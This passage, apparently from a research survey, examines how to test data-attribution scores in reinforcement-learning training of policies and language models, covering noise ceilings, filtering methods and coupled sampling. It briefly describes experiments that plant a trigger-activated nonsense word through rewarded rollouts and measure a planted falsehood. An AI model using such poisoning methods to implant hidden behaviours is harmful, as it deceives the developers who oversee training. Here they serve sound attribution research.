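| Random | −0.03 ± 0.06 | −0.02 ± 0.04 | −0.06 ± 0.03 | −0.07 ± 0.04 |
| TracIn | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 0.03 ± 0.08 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.04 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.19 ± 0.04 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.02 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.02 | 0.22 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.02 |

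RL-IF's scores contain some information about which groups matter. With three seeds, the 95% interval for the LDS of the version without the sampling effect is 0.03 to 0.35 on Ant and 0.10 to 0.33 on HalfCheetah. Its lead over TracIn is less certain, at 0.14 on Ant and 0.08 on HalfCheetah, or about 1.3 and 1.7 standard errors if the errors are independent. Liu and colleagues describe RL-IF as substantially better, and it leads on both robots and both measures, but three seeds are too few to be confident in that lead.

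The correlations are also low in absolute terms. A straight-line prediction from RL-IF scores would account for only 3% to 7% of the variance in the measured effects.

Each group was as large as a whole round, so the groups must have mixed records from both rounds to differ from one another. Liu and colleagues do not give the proportions or say what they deleted from the second round after resampling it. If they deleted slots, the limit of about 0.7 for perfect scores would apply to these results.

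### The noise ceiling

A low LDS can come from poor scores or noisy measurements. To tell these apart, one needs the noise ceiling, the correlation that perfect scores would have reached.

Suppose that the true effects of the groups have variance $\tau^2$, that a single run adds seed noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and that the researcher averages $R$ repeats per group. If runs for different groups share seeds and their noise has correlation $\rho$, a share $\rho$ of the noise moves all groups up or down together and cannot change their order. The rest has variance $\sigma^2(1-\rho)/R$. The reliability, meaning the share of the measured differences between groups that is real, is

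$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2(1-\rho)/R}.$$

Perfect scores predict the true effects exactly, and their correlation with the measured effects is the covariance $\tau^2$ divided by the product of the two standard deviations:

$$\text{ceiling} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2(1-\rho)/R}} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

The factor of 2 in the variance of a paired difference doesn't appear here, because ranking the groups doesn't involve subtracting a baseline run.

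The table shows the ceiling when $\tau^2=\sigma^2/32$, which makes the standard deviation of the group effects a little under a fifth of that of the seed noise.

| Repeats per group | $\rho=0$ | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

These ceilings are for Pearson correlations. If the effects are normally distributed, the ceilings for the LDS are at most 0.02 lower. A correlation of 0.9 may be optimistic for large groups, because two policies trained on different halves of a buffer will soon act differently. Coupling is therefore likely to help least for the removals that produce the clearest effects.

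Liu and colleagues don't report their test's ceiling, the correlation that perfect predictions would reach. If the ceiling was 0.71, RL-IF's 0.19 on Ant corresponds to a weak correlation of 0.27 with the true group effects. If it was 0.25, the same result corresponds to 0.76, which would be impressive for a method that does no retraining. Without the ceiling, RL-IF's correlation of 0.69 with single-record effects on FrozenLake is not evidence that it works better there than on Ant. Comparing RL-IF with TracIn on the same robot is safer, because the same ceiling applies to both.

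The formula also helps decide how many repeats each group should get. The standard error of a small correlation is about $1/\sqrt{J}$ for $J$ groups. Liu and colleagues' design has 100 groups and 32 repeats, or 3,200 runs for each seed, and in the example without coupling the ceiling is 7.1 standard errors. Spreading the same runs over 1,600 groups with two repeats each would lower the ceiling to 0.24 and the standard error to 0.025, so the ceiling would be 9.7 standard errors. A real relationship would be easier to detect, even though the LDS would be only a third as large. One repeat per group would be slightly better still, but estimating the ceiling requires at least two.

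### Estimating the ceiling

The researcher can estimate the ceiling by checking how well the measurements agree with themselves:

1. Split the repeats of every group into two halves. If the groups share seeds, put the same seeds into the same half for all groups, so that the shared noise still cancels.
2. Average the results within each half, and calculate the correlation $h$ between the two sets of averages across groups.
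3. Calculate the reliability of the full average as $2h/(1+h)$. This step, the Spearman–Brown formula, is necessary because each half has only half as many repeats and is therefore noisier than the full average.
4. Repeat with other random splits, average the values of $h$, and take the square root of the resulting reliability.

In the example with 32 uncoupled repeats, $h$ should be about 1/3, which gives a reliability of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.71. This estimate is imprecise. With 100 groups, the 95% interval for the ceiling runs from about 0.5 to 0.8. Dividing an LDS by its ceiling estimates the correlation with the true effects, but when the ceiling is low, the division magnifies every error. If $h$ is close to zero, the experiment was too noisy to judge any set of scores.

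Liu and colleagues ran 32 repeats per group, so if they kept the individual results, they could calculate a ceiling without further training. The ceiling would be the most useful number to add to their test.

The ceiling accounts only for noise in the measurements, but the scores can be noisy too. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* that gradient-based scores are sensitive to the randomness of training, and that averaging them over tens of independently trained models makes them much more accurate. In online reinforcement learning, an independently trained model would have collected different episodes, so it would have no scores for the original ones. Reruns from a shared checkpoint share the episodes of that round, so one could average the scores over them, but the averages would no longer explain one particular run.

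### Do the effects add up?

Summing scores makes sense only if effects are additive. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the LDS relies on this assumption, but Park and colleagues point out that most attribution methods rely on it anyway. Influence functions, for example, treat the model's output as a linear function of the weights on the training examples.

The lever game shows how badly the assumption can fail. Replaying the original run without any one of its three left pulls lowers the final probability of left by 0.064. Removing two lowers it by 0.176, compared with a predicted 0.127, and removing all three lowers it by 0.407, compared with a predicted 0.191. Removing a single pull makes little difference because the remaining pulls have a similar effect on training. Such redundancy is probably common, since a model may learn the same thing from many similar episodes.

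This also means that removing half the data measures a different quantity from leaving out one episode. In a half-removal test, a pull's contribution is its average effect when a random selection of the other pulls is missing. For the first pull, that average is 0.130, twice its leave-one-out effect. A score could predict one quantity well and the other badly.

In *dattri*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test on the same models, outside reinforcement learning. With logistic regression, every method beat random scores on both the leave-one-out test and the LDS. With a small neural network that classified handwritten digits, no method did well on the leave-one-out test, but TRAK averaged over 50 models still had a clearly positive LDS. Noise in the leave-one-out measurements may explain much of the difference, since Deng and colleagues trained only one model for each removed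 example. But one would also expect a difference if the two tests measure different quantities.

A direct test of additivity takes two separate groups of episodes, $A$ and $B$, and four runs with the same seed. If $Y$ is the result with nothing removed and the subscripts show what is missing, the interaction is

$$Y_{AB} - Y_A - Y_B + Y.$$

The estimated interaction between two removals is zero on average if their effects add up. If the runs are equally correlated, its variance is $4\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, twice that of a simple paired difference, so measuring it with the same precision takes twice as many seeds.

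A broader test fits the best possible additive scores and looks at what they leave unexplained. Park and colleagues discuss a regression that predicts the measured outcomes from which examples each subset contained. They regard it as an oracle for the LDS, but it may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of retrained models because it estimates a separate value for every example. The regression becomes feasible if the researcher sorts the episodes into, say, 20 blocks and always removes whole blocks, since 100 groups are enough to estimate 20 values roughly. If the fitted values explain much less of the variance in new groups than the reliability would allow, either the effects are not additive or the regression had too little data, and adding more groups would show which.

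A particular group can also be scored directly, without summing the values of its individual examples. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, wanted to credit people who had each supplied many training images for an image generator. They cite earlier work which found that such sums differ from the contribution of the whole group. They therefore score each contributor by the average gain from adding that person's images to different combinations of the other contributors' images. To save compute, they shrink the model and fine-tune it on each combination instead of retraining it in full. For a language model, the equivalent groups could be all prompts from one source or all episodes that one grader scored. Such a score would be much more relevant to a decision about that group than an LDS over random groups, but it would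 not measure the effects of single episodes within it.

### Other ways to score the predictions

The LDS is only one way to compare predicted and measured effects. The next table shows several measures for the five groups in the earlier example.

| Measure | Result | What it can miss about a single episode |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (LDS) | 0.70 | whether removing it helps or hurts, and by how much |
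| Pearson correlation | 0.86 | the same, and a few extreme groups can dominate the result |
| Sign agreement | 4 of 5 groups | the size of its effect, and opposite errors within a group |
| Typical error in predicted size | 3.2 points | opposite errors within a group |

Pearson's correlation depends on the spacing between groups as well as their order. It is higher here because the two groups with the most extreme predictions also had the most extreme outcomes. Like the LDS, it is unaffected by the overall scale and level of the scores.

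Sign agreement, unlike correlation, depends on the level of the scores. If every score in the example were 5 points higher, the correlations would stay the same, but agreement would fall from four groups to one. Agreement may overstate a method's accuracy when the groups are large, because removing half of the data will often slow learning whichever half is removed, so a method that always predicted harm would look accurate. When the effects are small, noise can flip the measured sign and make an accurate method look worse. If the true effects centre on zero and the ceiling is 0.71, even perfect scores would match the measured sign in only 75% of groups.

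In the example, the scores put the groups roughly in order but greatly exaggerate the effects. This exaggeration is visible in the typical error (the root of the mean squared difference) but not in the correlations. That error is 3.2 points, while predicting no change for every group would give an error of only 1.8 points. Measurement noise inflates the typical error, so the researcher should estimate the noise variance from the repeats and subtract it from the mean squared difference.

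The slope of a regression of measured effects on predicted ones is a more convenient check on size. It should be 1, but in the example it is 0.29. Unlike a correlation, the slope does not shrink on average when the measured effects are noisy, so it doesn't need a noise ceiling, though noise in the scores does reduce it. It would be useful to report the slope in any group test whose scores are meant to predict the size of an effect.

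One can also choose the groups by their scores instead of at random, by removing the top-ranked records and comparing the result with the removal of equally many random ones. This produces a far larger effect for the same number of runs. Suppose that scores and effects are normally distributed across 8,192 records with correlation $r$, and that effects are additive. The 819 records in the top tenth then have scores 1.755 standard deviations above average, and removing them changes the target by

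$$819\times 1.755\times r\,s \approx 1{,}437\,r\,s$$

more than removing an average group does. Random groups of the same size have effects with a standard deviation of only about $27\,s$. Even at $r=0.19$, the top-ranked group would lie ten standard deviations away from the average random group, so weak scores can pass this test easily. At that correlation, a record's score would correctly indicate whether its effect is above or below average only 56% of the time.

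## Judging scores by whether filtering improves training

A developer who only wants a better policy may not care how close any one episode's score is to its true effect. They can instead compare training that drops the lowest-scored data in every round with training that drops the same amount at random. If the policy learns faster when the scores choose what to drop, and the difference exceeds seed noise, the scores contain useful information. This test doesn't require measuring the effect of any single episode. It also takes fairly little compute, because the gains build up over many rounds and a few training runs are enough to detect them.

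### Filtering one round at a time

Hu and colleagues first ran a check close to a true removal experiment. They went back to the checkpoint at the start of a round, deleted every record with a negative score from that round's buffer, and trained on the rest. They compared the resulting policy's test return with that of the policy trained on the full buffer. They did this separately for each round, on three seeds. Filtering mostly raised the return, while deleting about as many random records mostly lowered it.

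In Highway, a driving simulation, the return dipped at round 9 of standard training, and filtering that round made it worse. Hu and colleagues explain that the scores can become unreliable when PPO fails to improve, because the method uses the round's own buffer to judge which updates are good. The scores may therefore be least reliable when training is failing, which is when a developer most needs them.

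Their training method, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), repeats this step in every round. The program scores the buffer, discards a share of the negatively scored records, trains on the rest, and collects the next buffer with the resulting policy. In six control tasks, with three seeds each, IIF matched standard PPO's performance in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Random filtering did worse than standard PPO.

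Hu and colleagues tried discarding different shares of the negatively scored records and reported the best result for each task. The best share was 50% in FrozenLake, Acrobot and Highway, 12.5% in MiniGrid and LunarLander, and 6.25% in BipedalWalker. Choosing the best of several noisy results overstates a method's benefit, but it can't explain the whole gain, because discarding almost any of the shares they tried worked better than standard training.

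If every negative score had the right sign and the effects added up, discarding all the negatively scored records should work best. In MiniGrid it did, with an average reduction of 75% in the number of rounds. In LunarLander, discarding all of them reduced the number of rounds by only 9% on average, compared with 28% for discarding one in eight. Hu and colleagues attribute the LunarLander result to effects that don't add up, but wrong signs among the weakly scored records would produce the same result.

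### Filtering several rounds together

Liu and colleagues built a similar method, RINSE, on their own scores:

1. Train normally for up to five rounds, and stop early if the average return falls.
2. Score every sample from those rounds with the version of RL-IF that leaves out the sampling effect.
3. Discard the samples with the most negative scores.
4. Go back to the starting checkpoint, repeat the updates on the remaining recorded data, and begin the next window from the resulting policy.

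They compared RINSE with standard PPO, random filtering and IIF on six control tasks, again with three seeds. All the filters used the same discard ratio, which Liu and colleagues had chosen because it worked well for IIF. The table shows the rollouts and time needed to approach and match standard PPO's best performance, as a percentage of what standard PPO needed.

| Task | Discard ratio | Rollouts, IIF | Rollouts, RINSE | Time, RINSE |
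|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 10% | 86% | 75% | 103% |
| HalfCheetah | 10% | 58% | 45% | 64% |
| LunarLander | 10% | 53% | 50% | 90% |
| BipedalWalker | 5% | 75% | 47% | 68% |
| Hopper | 10% | 72% | 64% | 89% |
| FrozenLake | 50% | 64% | 54% | 116% |

Liu and colleagues report an average saving of 42.8% in rollouts, although the figures in the table average about 44%. The saving in time is much smaller, because scoring and retraining lengthen each round by 62% to 128%. RINSE also reached higher returns. In Ant, the best average return rose from 734 to 1,643, with a standard error of 409.

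### Less toxic text

Both groups also trained GPT-Neo 2.7B, a language model from 2021, to write less toxic continuations, with three seeds per method. Hu and colleagues collected 256 answers in each of 109 rounds and discarded every negatively scored answer, about half of the data. IIF needed 33% of the rounds and 17% of the time that standard PPO took to reach the same performance. The large gain came from a version whose target function used only the advantage at the last token of each answer. With the usual surrogate for return as the target, IIF improved quickly at first but levelled off at the same performance as standard PPO.

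Liu and colleagues used a discard ratio of 10% for both filters. In wall-clock time, RINSE reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard PPO and more than twice as fast as IIF. To check that the model had not just learned to write nonsense, they compared continuations at the same level of toxicity. Those from RINSE were slightly more predictable to a separate language model, more varied and no more repetitive than those from standard PPO.

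In this experiment IIF trained only slightly faster than standard PPO, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it needed only a third as many rounds. The two set-ups differed in the discard ratio, the learning rate, the form of PPO and the number of parameters trained, so it is hard to say why the results differ. But the gain clearly depends on much more than the scores. Neither group reports results for a random filter on the toxicity task. That comparison matters most for the version that discarded half of the data, because it also took half as many gradient steps.

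### Does a gain mean that the scores are accurate?

A weak score can still make a useful filter, since even a correlation of 0.19 with the true effects separates the extremes of a large buffer from random data. The results of Liu and colleagues also suggest that a more accurate score doesn't always make a better filter. On FrozenLake, TracIn's scores matched the measured effects of single records slightly better than those of RL-IF without the sampling effect, but RINSE, which uses these RL-IF scores, saved more rollouts than IIF, which uses TracIn. Both gaps are within the noise of three seeds, so they are a reason to be cautious about assuming that more accurate scores make better filters, but they don't refute it. On Ant, TracIn's scores had almost no correlation with the group effects, but IIF still saved 14% of the rollouts, about four standard errors from zero.

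RINSE's gains also depend on how it chooses its windows. When Liu and colleagues replaced the early-stopping rule in step 1 with a fixed window, training on Ant and BipedalWalker became slow and erratic, even though the scoring method was the same. Step 4 repeats the updates on recorded data, so the gain within a window can't confirm any prediction about what data the altered policy would have collected.

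A filter can help training without measuring influence well. It may, for example, mainly remove records with bad advantage estimates. Hu and colleagues found that the most harmful records often had advantages with the wrong sign, such as a positive advantage for a step away from the goal. They then tried a filter that used no influence scores. It re-estimated each advantage by averaging the returns in the buffer, and discarded records where the two estimates had opposite signs and differed most. In FrozenLake this worked about as well as IIF. In MiniGrid, which has many more states and so fewer repeat visits to average over, it did no better than standard PPO and sometimes worse. IIF's scores there probably contain information that this filter misses.

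The filter may also work by making the updates smaller. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) discarded negatively scored episodes while training language models with PPO to solve reasoning problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, exact-match accuracy was 6 to 13 points higher than with ordinary PPO across five models. Shu and colleagues say the filter acts as a form of early stopping, because it discards more data as the model approaches convergence. If so, a lower learning rate or a shorter run might have produced part of the gain. Their method also gave more weight to the highest-scored episodes and calculated the scores from human-preferred solutions, so the comparison with PPO doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

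Random filtering is a good reply to the simplest version of this objection. If smaller buffers and fewer gradient steps were enough to improve training, random filtering would help too, but it hurt in the control tasks of Hu and colleagues. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) gives a clear example from supervised learning. Removing the examples that its method flagged as mislabelled, then retraining with the original recipe and seed, raised test accuracy by an average of 11.6 points over 22 settings. Removing the same number of random examples changed it by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. But another method, confident learning, reached almost the same accuracy while removing up to 2.8 times as many examples, so two quite different selections can produce almost the same gain.

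Random filtering doesn't control for gradient size. A TracIn score is large only if the record's gradient is large, so discarding the records with the most negative scores shrinks the update more than discarding random records does. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) shows how misleading gradient size can be. Nautiyal used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model and rewarded some early rollouts for containing a nonsense word, so that the model would learn to write it after a trigger. Nautiyal then ranked the rollouts with several attribution methods. A ranking by gradient size alone, which didn't use the nonsense word, found the rewarded rollouts 4.2 to 4.5 times as often as chance and did at least as well as the best attribution method on two of three seeds.

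A scored filter may also change the make-up of the buffer, which random filtering leaves roughly unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that local scores tend to be too high for records from late in an episode, so filtering by those scores will probably keep too many late records. A fairer control would discard random records with the same mix of gradient sizes, advantage signs and positions in the episode as the records the scored filter discards.

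Even with perfect controls, these experiments test only whether the lowest scores identify data that slow learning. They don't test whether the other scores are in the right order, or whether the policy learned something from the episodes with high scores. They also don't test scores for a behaviour that doesn't affect return. In the lever game, every policy earns the same reward, so filtering would produce no gain even if the scores were perfect. Hu and colleagues don't claim that their scores have a clear counterfactual meaning, and they call the single-round experiment a sanity check, which seems right.

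### A stronger removal test

A better experiment would keep the comparison with random removal but measure a behaviour, and would remove high-scored data as well as low-scored data:

1. Save the checkpoint and the full buffer from one round, and score every episode for its effect on a behaviour, such as how often the model flatters its users.
2. Choose equally large sets of the highest-scored, lowest-scored and random episodes, and a fourth set with the largest gradients. Draw a new random set for each seed.
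3. For each set, train from the checkpoint with those episodes at zero weight and the divisor unchanged. Use coupled seeds across the sets, and do no further filtering.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, measure both the behaviour and the return.

Suppose training has been making the behaviour more common, and a positive score means an episode contributed to the increase. The table compares each removal with removing random episodes.

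| What the scores measure | Highest-scored set removed | Lowest-scored set removed |
|---|---|---|
| effect on the behaviour | rate is lower | rate is higher |
| only the size of the gradient | rate is lower | rate is lower |
| nothing relevant | no difference | no difference |

Filtering experiments that remove only the lowest-scoring data are much worse at separating these cases. The fourth set shows how much gradient size alone matters.

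This would take far fewer runs than testing single episodes. Suppose that the behaviour's rate varies by 2 percentage points between runs, and that removing the highest-scored set leaves the rate 2 points lower than removing the lowest-scored set. Detecting the difference would take about 16 independent runs per set. If coupled runs had a correlation of 0.5, it would take ten seeds, or 40 runs for all four sets.

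Researchers have used most of the parts separately. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) removes one user's corrections from a robot's training by returning to the checkpoint before that user's first session, then repeating everyone else's sessions in the original order with the same seeds. Behavioural targets are common outside online reinforcement learning. *DATE-LM* (2025) removes top-ranked examples and measures how often the retrained model still repeats a planted falsehood. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports a 78% reduction in a harmful behaviour after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 30,000 training comparisons.

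*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) selects 1,600 of 64,000 training examples and, with the data order fixed, compares deleting them, doubling their weight and rewriting their answers. Doubling the weight of the highest-scored episodes would be a useful addition to the experiment above. If the effects are close to linear, this should raise the rate of the behaviour by roughly as much as deleting those episodes lowers it.

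Nautiyal has come closest to carrying out the whole design in online reinforcement learning. In an earlier version of the nonsense-word experiment, removing the rewarded rollouts and retraining lowered the rate of the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other rollouts at random changed it by exactly zero each time. The contrast is convincing, but the zeros are imprecise because the test used only 20 prompts and could easily miss a change of a few points. On one seed, the rate was also already close to 100%. Nautiyal chose the rollouts by knowing which ones had received the extra reward, so the experiment confirms that those rollouts caused the behaviour but doesn't test any attribution score. Repeating it with rollouts chosen by each method's scores would show how much of a known effect each method can find.

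## How long runs with shared seeds stay comparable

The estimate of ten seeds for the stronger removal test assumes that coupled runs end with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5. No published study appears to have measured this correlation for language-model runs forked from a checkpoint. It could be low, because one changed token may lead to a different answer, a different update and soon a different training run, in which case shared random numbers stop helping after a few rounds. It could also be high, because much of the randomness that determines a run's outcome may affect both runs in the same way even after their texts differ.

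### Turning shared noise into tokens

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program uses random numbers to choose one. A simple method divides the range from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as wide as the token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number. This works well for two levers but can work badly for a long list of tokens. Suppose 50 tokens are equally likely and training moves a little probability from the first to the last. All 49 boundaries between segments shift by that amount, so the policies before and after the change, given the same random number, disagree 49 times as often as necessary.

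The Gumbel-max trick gives every token its own random number. For token $i$ with probability $p_i$, the program draws $u_i$ between 0 and 1, computes $E_i=-\ln u_i$, and picks the token with the smallest $E_i/p_i$. This is like a race in which likelier tokens tend to finish sooner, and each token wins with probability exactly $p_i$. (The name comes from an equivalent form, which adds noise with a Gumbel distribution to each log-probability and picks the largest sum.) If two policies share the numbers $E_i$, they pick different tokens only when the race is close:

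| Next word | Shared $E$ | Original probability | Original time | Altered probability | Altered time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | 0.70 | 0.50 | **1.40** | 0.48 | 1.46 |
| big | 0.43 | 0.30 | 1.43 | 0.32 | **1.34** |
| old | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 3.00 |

The original policy writes "large" and the altered one writes "big". With most other draws they would have agreed.

The chance of agreement depends on the total variation distance $d$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the table it is 0.02. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, derive the bound as follows. Let $q_i$ be the altered policy's probabilities. Both policies pick token $j$ if, for every other token $i$,

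$$E_j < \frac{E_i}{\max(p_i/p_j,\; q_i/q_j)}.$$

The $E_i$ are independent exponential variables, and for such variables the chance that one comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{both pick } j] = \frac{1}{\sum_i \max(p_i/p_j,\; q_i/q_j)} \;\ge\; \frac{\min(p_j,q_j)}{\sum_i \max(p_i,q_i)}.$$

To get the inequality, multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by $\min(p_j,q_j)$, which leaves each term in the denominator no larger than $\max(p_i,q_i)$. Over all tokens, the smaller probabilities add up to $1-d$ and the larger ones to $1+d$. Adding up the chances for all $j$ gives

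$$\Pr[\text{same token}] \ge \frac{1-d}{1+d}.$$

No method can make two policies agree with probability above $1-d$, because they can't both pick token $j$ more often than the policy less likely to pick it does. For small $d$, shared Gumbel noise therefore produces at most about twice as many disagreements as the best method. In the table's example, the exact formula gives 2.4% disagreement, compared with a guaranteed upper limit of 3.9% and a minimum of 2% for any method. When Daliri and colleagues compared Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma model with its 2-billion-parameter version, agreement was often close to the maximum.

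### How long a reply stays identical

The two replies are identical only if the policies agree on every token. If $d$ is the same at each position, the probability that replies of $L$ tokens are identical is at least $\big(\frac{1-d}{1+d}\big)^L$, or roughly $e^{-2dL}$.

| Distance $d$ per token | 30 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.135 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.994 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
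| 0.00001 | 0.9994 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The toxicity experiment of Liu and colleagues used 30-token answers, so coupling could keep most answers identical even at $d=0.001$. At that distance, the guarantee is useless for a model that reasons for thousands of tokens. In practice $d$ varies along the text, and the guarantee depends on its sum over all tokens. Many tokens are nearly certain under both policies and add almost nothing to this sum.

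With the best possible coupling at each token, a 1,000-token reply would stay identical 37% of the time at $d=0.001$. Coupling whole replies can do much better. Suppose each token is a coin toss that lands heads with probability 0.5 under the original policy and 0.501 under the altered one. The total variation distance between the two distributions of 1,000-toss sequences is about 0.025, so a suitable coupling could keep about 97.5% of the sequences identical.

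The original and altered runs can also be coupled over whole replies instead of token by token. Let $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ be the probabilities that the original and altered policies give to a whole reply $y$. The altered run keeps the original reply with probability $\min(1, Q(y)/P(y))$. Otherwise it draws new replies from its own policy, accepting each with probability $\max(0, 1-P(y)/Q(y))$, until it accepts one. The resulting replies follow the altered policy's distribution exactly, and the method draws an average of one new reply per prompt, the same as ordinary sampling. However, the researcher must keep the original policy's weights from every round to compute $P$ for the new replies. The advantage over token-by-token coupling also depends on how the policies differ. If the altered policy's only change is to use one rare token slightly more often, coupling whole replies keeps hardly more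 of them identical than the best token-by-token coupling does. No published retraining check appears to have used this method.

### After the first different token

Once two replies contain different tokens, the policies continue from different texts, and their next-token probabilities can be far apart. The replies still share noise at each position, but the same position may now fall in a different sentence in each reply. If one reply uses two tokens where the other uses one, its later words are offset by one position, so even words that appear in both replies are sampled with different noise.

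The target function can still remain correlated, because it usually depends on much coarser features than the exact text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) describes a model that was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. The model wrote the same first 102 tokens every time, then gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" in 992 replies and "New York City" in the other eight. A sensible grader would give both answers the same score.

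*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) reports that when models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families shared sampling noise, benchmarks led to the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. If the whole reduction came from lower variance in the difference between two models' scores, the largest reduction would correspond to a correlation of about 0.75 between those scores. Two policies whose training differs by one episode are much more alike than two separately developed models, at least at first. But the paper's result covers only single replies from finished models, so it doesn't include feedback through training.

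The same work found that coupling changed how often one model beat another when a strong language model judged pairs of replies. The share of pairs in which one run comes out ahead depends on the coupling, but the average difference does not, so a retraining check should report the average difference rather than a win rate.

### From one reply to the next round

When a reply differs between the two runs, its effect on training depends first on its reward. If both versions earn the same reward, the other replies in the group keep the same advantages, and only the gradient of the changed reply differs. If the rewards differ, the advantage of every reply in the group changes, because GRPO computes advantages relative to a group baseline.

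This is most severe when the group was unanimous. Suppose all eight replies to a prompt were correct in the original run, so the model learned nothing from them. In the altered run, one different token leads to one wrong answer, and all eight replies now contribute to the model's update. Sakib calculates the advantages for the same pattern of rewards, caused by a grading error, as $-2.47$ for the reply marked wrong and $+0.35$ for each of the other seven. In a group that was split four and four, one flipped reward shifts the other replies' advantages less, by 0.2 to 0.3.

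The policy is updated on every reply in a round, so the two runs receive identical data only if all the replies match. The toxicity experiment produced 1,920 tokens per round. The probability that an entire round stays identical would be at least 0.68 at $d=0.0001$, but this lower bound falls to 0.02 at $d=0.001$. A round of 512 replies with 8,000 tokens each contains about four million tokens, and $d$ would have to be below one in ten million to guarantee a 50% chance that the round stays identical. Removing one episode from a reasoning run will therefore probably change some text in the next round. Each change adds a small difference to the update, which increases $d$ in the round after that.

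How much correlation is left depends on when luck decides the outcome. Suppose the two runs share all their luck up to some round and then behave independently, but with the same expected result given what they shared. The correlation between their final results is then

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f(\theta_T)\mid \text{shared luck}]\big)}{\text{Var}\big(f(\theta_T)\big)},$$

the fraction of the final variance that the shared rounds have already decided. If the first 20 rounds after the fork decide 60% of it, $\rho$ is 0.6 even if no two replies match afterwards. If they decide 2%, nearly all the benefit of coupling is lost.

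### How small differences grow in training

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured how much a small change to a network's weights affects the rest of ordinary supervised training. They trained a network to some point, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. They then trained both copies on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness fixed. One type of change imitated a single extra gradient step, which is close to the effect of removing one.

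They compared the finished networks by moving in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring how far the loss rose above the level expected from the two ends. A large rise, called a barrier, means that the networks ended in different low-loss regions. In a small image classifier, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes made only 0.5% of the way through training produced much smaller barriers. After half of training, only changes about a tenth the size of the initial random weights produced any barrier.

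Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks were generally orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialized ones. This is encouraging for language models, since reinforcement learning on them usually starts from a pre-trained model. But longer pre-training could make OLMo, a language model, less stable when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. The image classifier was less stable when trained with Adam than with plain gradient descent, and more stable with larger batches. The distance between the two copies did not grow exponentially, although a simple linear model of training predicts that it would.

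These experiments only partly show how $\rho$ behaves in online reinforcement learning. Both copies trained on the same data throughout, so the results measure how far runs separate through updates alone. When a policy collects its own data, the runs can also separate because their data differ. However, two networks on opposite sides of a barrier can still have the same accuracy. In the fine-tuned language models, the distance between the weights had little or no relation to the height of the barrier, so it is a poor substitute for measuring the target function.

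The closest evidence from reinforcement learning comes from the economic simulation, where coupled training runs ended with correlations of 0.68 to 0.99. Sharma also compared the typical gap between two runs on the same seed with the variation between seeds. The gap was about 6% of that variation for economic output under the combined objective, but 50% to 70% for wealth inequality. The same pair of runs can therefore stay close on one target function while moving far apart on another.

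The correlation doesn't have to fall as training continues. In the lever game it rises from 0.61 after the second round to 0.64 after the third, because two learners that make the same choice in the second round tend to settle on the same lever. The runs in the economic simulation may settle into fiscal regimes in much the same way.

### When rounding breaks the match

On real hardware, the same random numbers and weights often produce different tokens, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In ordinary double precision, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many cores, and how the programs that do this, called kernels, divide the work depends partly on how many requests they are processing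 together.

Thinking Machines Lab identifies this dependence on the batch as the main reason language-model servers give varying answers. In its Feynman experiment, the model always took the most probable token, so there was no sampling noise, but 1,000 requests still produced 80 different replies. With kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

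Batch dependence is especially harmful to coupled runs because a change in one reply can alter an unrelated one. Suppose the altered policy finishes a reply three tokens early. The batch is then briefly one reply smaller, so the kernels may add numbers in a different order for the remaining replies, which may change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen in one of them. If rounding can change 2.5% of a model's answers even when no episode is removed, it could easily hide the effect of removing one.

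Zhang, Ding and colleagues list other sources of numerical differences: the type of processor, operations whose order depends on which thread finishes first, and the number of processors that share a model's calculations. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) offers kernels that keep operations in the same order however many processors share the work. Without such kernels, a researcher can use the same type and number of processors for both runs.

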